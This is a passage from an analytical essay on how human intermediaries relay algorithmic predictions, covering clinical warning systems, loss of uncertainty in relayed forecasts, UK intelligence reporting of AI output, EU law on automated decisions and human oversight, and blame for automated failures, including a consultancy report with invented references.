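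Subbe, Duller and Bellomo (2017), in *Effect of an automated notification system for deteriorating ward patients*, studied two ward areas of a British hospital. With automated notification, notifications to the response team rose from 405 to 524, and deaths fell from 173 among 2,139 patients (8.1%) to 147 among 2,263 (6.5%). *Automated alert and activation of medical emergency team using early warning score* reports that automatic activation in Seoul shortened the time between a patient's first abnormal signs and the call to the team.

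These results are the best evidence for removing an intermediary. But the systems also calculated scores automatically, and in Riyadh and Britain they changed how the hospital monitored patients. A nurse who calculates a score by hand can make a mistake or get to it late. The hospitals might have gotten much of the same benefit from a computer that calculated the score and showed it to the ward nurse.

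Nurses in San Diego escalated more than half of their alerts, but nurses in an intensive care unit for children escalated fewer than one in 20. *Barriers and facilitators to effective electronic health record-based sepsis screening* describes this unit, where the bedside nurse had to score the patient after each automatic alert, and a high score triggered a meeting at the bedside. In the first group of patients, 895 alerts led to 503 completed nurse screens, of which 40 were positive. In the second, 925 alerts led to 532 completed screens, of which 12 were positive.

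The nurses' screening spared physicians many false alarms if the nurses were right. However, nurses left more than 40% of the alerts unscreened, and the counts can't show how many children with sepsis were among those alerts or among the negative screens. Most nurses in the unit liked the bedside meetings, but only 45% thought the whole process changed patients' care.

### Recent trials

Newer trials are larger and use better models, but they still compare a complete system with usual care. One trial, summarised in NEJM Journal Watch, randomised 74 hospital units with about 60,000 admissions. In-hospital mortality was 0.55% in units with the warning system and 0.95% in the others, or one fewer death per 250 patients.

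Unlike most warning systems, this one used nurses' documentation as its input. Nurses who are worried about a patient may write more notes or check on the patient more often, and an algorithm can detect this before laboratory results change. The nurse's private information then reaches the physician through the algorithm's output, whether or not the nurse telephones. The trial can't separate the benefit of this information from the benefit of having an alert at all.

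*Implementation of an AI-Based Clinical Decision Support System Predicting In-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (2026) reports on several Korean hospitals that introduced an AI alert on their wards at different times. Patients with sepsis received stronger antibiotics 2.6 hours sooner with the system, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. The researchers didn't measure whether staff had acknowledged the alerts, so they couldn't tell whether a weak effect was due to the predictions or to staff not reading the alerts.

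In October, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) published a plan for a randomised trial of a similar system in *Clinical Effectiveness of AI-Based Cardiac Arrest Prediction System for General Ward Patients*. Hospitals will switch to the system one after another in random order, which should address some of the doubts about before-and-after studies, but not the question of who should get the alert.

### Do more layers weaken the effect?

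Nurses and physicians can disagree about whether an alert changed a patient's care. Ginestra, Giannini and Schweickert (2019), in *Clinician Perception of a Machine Learning-Based Early Warning System*, surveyed hospital staff about alerts for severe sepsis. Among nurses, 30% said the alert had changed how they managed the patient, compared with 9% of "providers" (physicians and others who can prescribe). Nurses were also more likely to find the alert helpful (42%, compared with 16% of providers).

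This may mean that alerts influence physicians less when nurses relay them. It may also mean that nurses act on alerts in ways physicians don't notice. With CHARTwatch, a Canadian warning system covered in *Machine Learning in Causal Effect Estimation and Causal Evaluation of ML‐Enabled Interventions*, nurses used the risk information to decide how closely to watch patients and which nurse to assign to each. Nurses can do both without a physician's order. Some physicians may also have suspected sepsis before the alert, as many did at Duke, in which case it would have changed little.

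Xu and colleagues' review suggests that AI systems work more reliably when fewer steps separate their output from action. The systems with clear benefits were linked directly to something the user could do at once. In colonoscopy, for example, software marks a possible polyp on the screen while the doctor is looking at it. Results were more variable for sepsis systems, whose alerts several clinicians had to interpret and escalate. *Barriers and facilitators to optimal sepsis care* reports that staff valued predictions more when the alert came with a specific intervention.

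The difference between polyps and sepsis is only weak evidence about the effect of intermediaries, because doctors can see a polyp and remove it on the spot, whereas sepsis is hard to diagnose however few people relay the alert. Xu and colleagues also offered the pattern as an interpretation and did not grade the quality of the studies behind it.

Kaiser's programme doesn't fit the theory well, because it had more layers than the St Louis trials and a much clearer reduction in deaths. Perhaps layers do less harm when each person in the chain has time set aside for the task and somebody checks that treatment follows. The charge nurses in St Louis received alerts by pager and were told to relay them by telephone, while also running a ward.

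### Testing the route separately

No published trial seems to have varied only who receives the alert. Comparing results across hospitals is a poor substitute, because the model, the patients and the response also differ. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, a recent systematic review, found that alerts went to remote nurses in one study, bedside nurses in another and attending physicians in several more. The studies that sent alerts to physicians tested a different technology, AI that reads electrocardiograms.

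Studies also measure time to treatment from different starting points. *Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments*, a meta-analysis, found a 22% lower risk of death with electronic alerts. Of the studies it used for treatment times, nine measured from admission, six from triage, and others from the alert itself or the first signs of sepsis. A way of relaying alerts that looks an hour faster in one study may only have been timed from a later point.

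A direct test would use the same model and alert threshold on every ward, and randomly assign each ward's alerts to go to either the physician or a dedicated nurse. Researchers would record when each person learned of the alert and what they did next. Detecting a difference in time to antibiotics would take fairly few patients. To detect a fall in mortality from 10% to 9%, they would need about 13,500 patients with alerts in each group, before allowing for similarities between patients on the same ward. Kaiser's 19 hospitals had nearly 44,000 hospital stays with alerts in three and a half years, so a system of that size could probably finish the trial in two or three years.

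## What happens to uncertainty and responsibility along the way

A trial of alert routes could show whether a nurse's call brings antibiotics sooner, but not how much of the uncertainty in the score reaches the physician. In 1958 the organisation theorists James March and Herbert Simon described how such uncertainty usually gets lost when someone draws a conclusion from evidence and passes on the conclusion instead of the evidence. They called this uncertainty absorption.

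Hansen and Borch (2021), in *The absorption and multiplication of uncertainty in machine‐learning‐driven finance*, quote March and Simon's account of uncertainty absorption, which leaves the recipient of a message "severely limited" in judging whether it is correct. The recipient can check it against other messages, but otherwise has to rely on trust in the source and knowledge of its biases. March and Simon's own example is fairly harmless, since staff turn a mass of questionnaires into a few statistical tables and nobody would prefer to have the questionnaires.

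Summarizing a forecast can do harm when the decision depends on what the summary left out. Suppose a model puts the chance that a supplier will miss a delivery at 60%. An analyst tells the head of purchasing that a missed delivery is "likely", and the head of purchasing tells the director, "I recommend that we switch supplier." If switching costs €65,000 and a missed delivery costs €100,000, switching saves money only when the chance is above 65%. The company should therefore stay at 60% and switch at 75%, but "likely" could describe either chance.

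"Likely" could describe both figures. The Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment (PHIA), who sets standards for British intelligence analysts, publishes a "Probability Yardstick" that assigns a range to each such word. In *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025), "likely" means roughly 55 to 75%. Readers without a yardstick differ much more. According to Full Fact's *How to communicate uncertainty*, some people take "likely" to mean a 60% chance and others 30%. Some who hear "likely" from several sources also wrongly conclude that the event is "very likely". A director who heard it from the analyst, the head of purchasing and a consultant could easily make this mistake, even if all three had relied on the same model's output.

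The 60% is itself an estimate, and the director hears the same recommendation whether it rests on many cases or few. If the model based the figure on 1,000 similar suppliers, 600 of whom missed a delivery, the true rate is probably between 57% and 63%. If it based the figure on ten suppliers, six of whom missed one, the range is about 31% to 83%.

An honest intermediary can also discard information by summarising for their own purposes. Deimen and Szalay, in *Information and Communication in Organizations*, model people who reduce what they see to whatever is relevant to themselves. If a forecast gives an 80% chance of selling 100 units and a 20% chance of selling 200, a finance analyst might report the average, 120, because that is what finance needs for its budget. A warehouse manager who stocked 120 units would then have a 20% chance of running out.

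When a model is opaque, neither the intermediary nor the decision-maker can see how it works, so the decision-maker is trusting someone who is also taking the model on trust. Hansen and Borch drew on interviews with 45 people who used machine learning in finance. They argue that the models reduce uncertainty about markets but add uncertainty about how the models themselves reach their predictions.

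### What people leave out when they pass on a forecast

*The Transmission of Reliable and Unreliable Information* (Graeber, Noy and Roth, 2025) reports a series of online experiments, with more than 5,000 participants, that compared the same message with and without an intermediary. Some participants listened to short spoken forecasts about house prices in an American city and a retailer's revenue. They then recorded voice messages passing the forecasts on, with a bonus for changing listeners' beliefs as much as the originals did. Other participants heard either an original or a relayed version.

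The researchers varied whether each forecast predicted a rise or a fall and how reliable it sounded. In some versions only a few words differed, such as "definitely" or "possibly". In others the speaker's fluency, sources and credentials changed too.

Relaying a forecast lost 34% of the information about what it predicted and 91% of the information about its reliability. People who heard the original forecasts changed their beliefs roughly twice as much after a reliable one as after an unreliable one, while people who heard relayed versions changed theirs by about the same amount after either.

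Fewer than 30% of the longest tenth of the relayed messages mentioned reliability, even though these messages were about as long as the originals, so lack of room wasn't the reason. Nor had the speakers forgotten it, since they could say afterwards how reliable the forecast had been, and they rated this as just as important to pass on as the prediction. When the researchers paid explicitly and equally for both, speakers still lost about 70% of the reliability information and 30% of the prediction. The gap between the two losses disappeared when text on the recording screen reminded speakers to convey both.

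That is encouraging for workplaces, because a line is easy to add to a form. The decision-maker can also ask how reliable the information is. In a large collection of everyday British conversations, Graeber and colleagues found that people requesting information almost never did so. Answers were more likely to mention reliability when the question hinted at it.

The speakers were amateurs relaying strangers' opinions in one-way messages, and the forecasts came from people, not algorithms. A nurse on the telephone can answer a follow-up question, and professionals may do better, though not always. Graeber and colleagues cite a retrospective by RAND, an American research organisation, on the 2002 US intelligence estimate of Iraq's weapons. The full estimate contained qualifiers that its authors dropped from the summary, and officials treated the conclusions as more definite at each step up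 the hierarchy.

In the experiment, relaying made unreliable forecasts seem more reliable than they were and reliable ones seem less so. It did not make forecasts sound more certain on average. An intermediary can therefore also keep a decision-maker from learning that a forecast was unusually good.

### What British officials wanted to know about AI

Britain's intelligence standards also date from the Iraq war. In 2004 Lord Butler's review found that key pre-war judgements had not properly reflected the limits of the intelligence behind them, and the government created the post of PHIA in response. British analysts now report likelihood and confidence separately. They use the yardstick to express likelihood, rate the soundness of its basis as high, moderate or low, and briefly explain where the remaining doubt comes from.

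This separates the two things that Graeber's speakers tended to merge. But a research brief from the US National Intelligence University reports complaints that confidence levels suggest false precision, and that they confuse readers, partly because the same factors affect both measures.

In 2023 Britain's Joint Intelligence Organisation and its signals intelligence agency, GCHQ, asked the Alan Turing Institute how analysts should present findings that came partly or wholly from AI. For *AI and Strategic Decision-Making*, Hughes, Carter and colleagues (2024) reviewed the literature and held interviews and focus groups with 30 people, mostly analysts and other officials. In January 2024 they ran an exercise in which 16 senior officials discussed a threat to an election, using output from an imaginary but plausible classification system.

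The officials questioned the AI's findings much more closely than is usual for other intelligence. A minority wanted technical details about the system, such as its past performance, testing and training data. All of them were uncomfortable with a model that nobody could interpret. They were more willing to believe that AI had spotted an event than that it had identified the cause. They saw its output as a reason to investigate, but not as enough to justify high-stakes action.

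They trusted the output more when sources that didn't use AI agreed with it. That is sensible if the sources are independent. Suppose that the AI puts the chance of foreign interference at 60%. A human source, who reports interference 80% of the time when it is happening and 20% of the time when it isn't, now reports it too. The odds become

(60 × 0.8) : (40 × 0.2) = 48 : 8

which is a probability of 86%. If the source had merely read the same social media posts as the AI, the probability would still be about 60%. An analyst who reports that two sources agree should therefore also report whether they share any data.

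The officials' knowledge of AI varied widely. Those with technical expertise led the discussion, which left others out of parts of it, and one participant "just didn't feel confident enough to make a decision". The participants considered it essential to have an expert in the room.

Everyone in the exercise discussed AI output, so we can't tell how the officials would have treated the same finding from a human source. They also knew that researchers were watching, as Hughes and colleagues acknowledge. They had little experience of AI in this role, and the researchers expected them to demand less assurance as they became familiar with it.

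### One confidence rating for a whole model

Hughes and colleagues recommend a deliberate form of uncertainty absorption, which they call "dimensionality reduction". The analyst reduces several technical measures, such as error rates and the origin of the training data, to two: the model's accuracy and its consistency over time. The analyst then combines these into a single "statistical confidence" rating. This rating influences the choice of a yardstick term and the confidence statement, which are all the decision-maker sees.

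The procedure suits busy ministers, but accuracy is a risky measure to carry forward. Suppose that a system looks for hostile accounts among 10,000, of which 200 really are hostile. It flags 90% of the hostile accounts and, by mistake, 5% of the others:

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile | 180 | 20 |
| Genuine | 490 | 9,310 |

The system classifies 9,490 accounts correctly, so its accuracy is about 95%. But of the 670 accounts it flags, 180, or 27%, are hostile. A minister deciding whether to act against a flagged account needs the 27% figure, which nobody could work out from the accuracy alone. Analysts would have the measures needed to calculate it, so if it didn't reach the minister, the cause would be the choice of what to report.

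The other recommendations would let readers recover some of this detail. Hughes and colleagues propose a layered report, with a main text that any reader can understand and technical annexes available on request. They also ask PHIA to draft standard wording for AI's limitations and to set a threshold for when a report should mention AI at all. Most people they consulted thought the final report would usually need to say little more than that analysts had used AI.

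They also recommend training for analysts, basic briefings for decision-makers and their staff, short, optional expert briefings just before high-stakes meetings, and a formal accreditation scheme for AI systems.

There is little public evidence that the government has adopted these proposals. In *AI will be key to future national security decision making*, the news release that accompanied the study in April 2024, the deputy prime minister, Oliver Dowden, promised only to "carefully consider" its findings. PHIA's public guide to uncertainty, published 11 months later, doesn't mention AI. Neither do the analytical standards that PHIA (2025) published on the same day. Under those standards, analysts should record their methods but can choose whether to mention them in the report, so they could comply without ever telling a minister that a judgement relied on a model.

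British agencies may have classified guidance. Privacy International's *Artificial Intelligence Agencies*, published in November 2026, had to infer how they use AI from limited public information, other countries' practices and what the tools can do.

### Caveats that inform and caveats that stop people acting

If an intermediary passes on every doubt, the decision-maker may do nothing. Analysts' Uncertainty Toolkit's *Presenting and communicating uncertainty* warns that decision-makers may feel an analysis is useless when uncertainty is large. But the uncertainty remains even if the intermediary leaves it out, and Issues in Science and Technology's *Communicating Uncertainty* points out that decision-makers who don't know how strong the evidence is have to guess, and may guess wrong.

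Caveats may reduce trust in the intermediary less than many fear. Full Fact reports that phrases such as "figures could be higher or lower" slightly reduced readers' trust in the figures and in the journalists reporting them. *A review of the effects of uncertainty in public science communication* (Gustafson and Rice, 2020) covered 48 experiments and found mixed results, which varied with the type of uncertainty. These studies mostly concern the public. A manager who acts on the same analyst's figures every month has more reason to value candour, because an unexplained failure may damage trust in the analyst more than a caveat would have.

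A caveat is most useful when it could change what the decision-maker does. In the supplier example, switching is worthwhile above 65%. If the estimate is based on 1,000 suppliers, the range is 57 to 63%, all below that figure, so the analyst can safely leave the range out of a short briefing. If the estimate is based on ten, the range is 31 to 83%. The best guess still favours staying, but the director might want to pay for an inspection before deciding, and wouldn't think of it without the caveat.

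To apply this test, the analyst has to know the 65% figure, which depends on costs that the director may know better. An analyst who guesses those costs has begun to make the director's decision. When the analyst doesn't know the costs, it is safer to give the number with a few words about its basis, such as "60%, but from only ten suppliers", which takes no longer to say than "I recommend that we switch supplier".

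### When producing a score counts as making the decision

Whoever turns an estimate into a recommendation takes on part of the decision, and courts may later have to work out whose decision it was. The answer matters under European data protection law because Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing, if it has legal effects for them or affects them to a similar degree. The right has exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent.

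Even when the contract or consent exception applies, the person affected can demand human intervention, give their own view and contest the decision. Yurrita, Verma and colleagues (2025) explain in *Towards Effective Human Intervention in Algorithmic Decision-Making* that whoever intervenes must have the competence and authority to change the algorithm's output.

In December 2023, the Court of Justice of the European Union made it harder for organisations to escape Article 22 by putting a person between the algorithm and the outcome. In case C-634/21, SCHUFA, Germany's main credit agency, had calculated a score that estimated how likely a woman was to repay her debts, and a lender that received information from SCHUFA refused her a loan. She asked how SCHUFA had reached the score. The agency explained its method in broad terms but withheld the details and weights as a trade secret. It also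 argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

The Court ruled that producing the score can itself be an automated decision if the recipient "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score almost always led banks to refuse a loan. The Court reasoned that a narrower reading would leave a gap in people's protection. The agency would owe no explanation because it hadn't made the decision, and the lender couldn't give one because it didn't know how the agency had calculated the score.

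It matters in law whether a human adds judgement. If a loan officer refuses everyone whose score from a credit agency is below a cut-off, the officer is only passing on the result, and the agency's calculation may count as the decision. The score is one piece of evidence among several if the officer examines the applicant's circumstances and has real freedom to lend anyway.

Refusal rates alone can't distinguish these cases. Suppose a bank refuses 980 of 1,000 applicants with low scores. Its officers may have simply followed the score, or they may have studied each file and found the score nearly always right. Better evidence would be how long they spent on each file, what else they read and whether a manager ever challenged them for departing from the score. The Court set no percentage at which reliance becomes strong.

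The ruling doesn't apply to every intermediary. It concerned credit scores, and Article 22 covers only decisions about individuals that seriously affect them. A sales forecast isn't covered, even if the manager follows the analyst uncritically.

### The right to an explanation and the duty of oversight

In February 2025 the Court ruled on what sort of explanation people can demand. In Case C-203/22, an Austrian mobile phone company had refused someone a contract costing €10 a month after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. The Court held that the person was entitled to a concise, intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to turn their data into that result. A complex formula isn't enough, but saying how far different personal data would have changed the outcome may be. If the company claims a trade secret, it must show the disputed information to the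 regulator or court, which decides how much to disclose.

An explanation of this kind also gives intermediaries a true reason to pass on, so they don't need to invent one. A loan officer, for example, can tell a customer that the application would have succeeded without last year's missed payments.

The EU's AI Act adds a duty that applies before anyone complains. Under Article 14, developers must design "high-risk" systems, including many used in recruitment and credit scoring, so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. Article 26 requires the organisations using these systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority,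 so an intermediary who can only read out a score would not qualify.

Under the Act's original timetable, most of these duties would apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them until no later than December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Under the proposed timetable, a bank would not yet have to comply.

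Human oversight also gives the overseer power, which they may use to pursue aims that the person in charge doesn't share. *Challenging the Human-in-the-loop in Algorithmic Decision-making* distinguishes the strategic decision-maker, such as a minister who chooses an algorithm, from the officials who make the final decision in each case. It proves that the minister can choose the wrong algorithm by ignoring what officials will do with it, even if those officials can change only a limited share of its recommendations.

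Suppose that algorithm A would get 80 of every 100 job seekers into work if officials followed it, and algorithm B would get 76. Officials dislike A's recommendations and change enough of them to lower its result to 70, but their changes to B's recommendations lower its result only to 74. The minister should choose B, although A did better in testing. The minister answers to parliament for the total, even though it depends on changes made by many officials, each in only a few cases.

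### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish, who later studied the nurses at Duke, described a different mismatch between control and blame, which she called a "moral crumple zone". Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, the nearest human takes the blame when a system they barely controlled fails, which protects the system's reputation and its makers.

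One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve had stuck open, but a light on the control panel showed only that the command to close it had been sent, not that it had closed. Early accounts nonetheless stressed the operators' errors.

The idea also fits a 2018 crash in Arizona, in which Uber's self-driving test car hit and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road. Investigators criticised both Uber's safety culture and the safety driver, who had been watching a video on a phone. Prosecutors didn't charge the company, but the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. The driver was clearly at fault, so this is a case of blame being concentrated on one person rather than placed on an innocent one.

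An intermediary can easily end up in this position. The nurses at Duke couldn't see why a card had turned red, had no authority to treat, and depended on a busy physician answering the phone. If a patient died after a delay, an inquiry would find a red card and a nurse's name. It would be fair to hold the nurses responsible for whether and when they called and how accurately they reported the card, because they controlled those things. But the hospital chose the alert threshold and the staffing, and the developers built the model.

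The Dutch intelligence officers, by contrast, chose the locations themselves. But they replaced the algorithm's predictions without telling anyone, so a manager whose patrols found nothing would probably have blamed the algorithm. Having an adviser may make a decision feel less lonely, but it doesn't show who could have prevented a mistake. People could work that out from a log of outputs, messages and decisions.

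### An adviser's report with invented references

Some intermediaries have both the control and the money to bear responsibility. In 2025 the Australian government published a report from the consulting firm Deloitte, for which it had agreed to pay about A$440,000. The report examined a computer system that helps penalise job seekers who miss their obligations. Christopher Rudge, a researcher at the University of Sydney, noticed that the report cited academic works that didn't exist, including a book attributed to a law professor at his university. The report also contained an invented quotation from a court judgment.

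Deloitte issued a corrected version, disclosed in it that staff had used a language model for part of the work, and agreed to repay the last instalment of its fee. It did not publicly say that AI had caused the errors, although invented references are a well-known fault of language models. The department said that the report's substance and recommendations had not changed.

If the references did come from the model, Deloitte acted as a conduit where its client was paying for checking. The government could reasonably have assumed that a large firm had read the works it cited. The bank experiment pointed to the same danger of putting a human label on unchecked output, though here the label was a company's name rather than a banker's.

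Rudge could catch the errors because the report cited its evidence, and anyone can look up a reference. If Deloitte had delivered only a page of recommendations, as busy clients often prefer, the same errors could have influenced its advice without leaving anything for an outsider to check.

### How human involvement looks to the people affected

People subject to a decision may care about human involvement even when it doesn't change the result. Yurrita and colleagues studied this with a system that Amsterdam had suggested for detecting illegal holiday rentals. They first interviewed 21 holiday rental landlords, who judged a decision-maker by whether a human took part, what type of model it used and where its data came from.

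The researchers then ran an online experiment with 223 participants, who read about a city that used either an automated system alone or a human working with one. The descriptions also varied in whether the system used fixed rules or probabilities and whether its data were public. Participants rated the decision-maker's ability, benevolence and integrity, and how fair the process was.

Participants saw the human and AI together as more able and more benevolent than the AI alone, and an exploratory analysis suggested that they also saw the pair as having more integrity. Neither the model nor the data alone had a clear effect on perceived integrity. Participants who rated ability and integrity higher also considered the process fairer, and these two ratings seemed to account for the link between human involvement and fairness. The evidence for this explanation is weaker than the evidence from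 comparing the decision-makers, because the researchers varied who made the decision but only measured the ratings. Participants who already found the process fair may have rated the decision-maker more favorably as a result.

Earlier experiments gave less reason to expect a benefit. Yurrita and colleagues cite two that found no significant difference in perceived fairness between full automation and human supervision. In one, the human supervised every decision, and in the other, only those where the AI's confidence was low. A third found that having a human evaluate the system's advice could make the procedure seem fairer for simple tasks. The human's role may therefore matter more than their presence, though the experiments also differed in other ways.

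In all of these experiments, the human shared in the decision or supervised it. None tested someone who explains an algorithm's output to a separate decision-maker, so it is still unknown how a loan applicant would view the analyst who briefed the loan committee. Fairness ratings also do not show that a decision was fair. A city could raise its ratings by having an official approve every automated finding, without better protecting landlords from wrongful fines.
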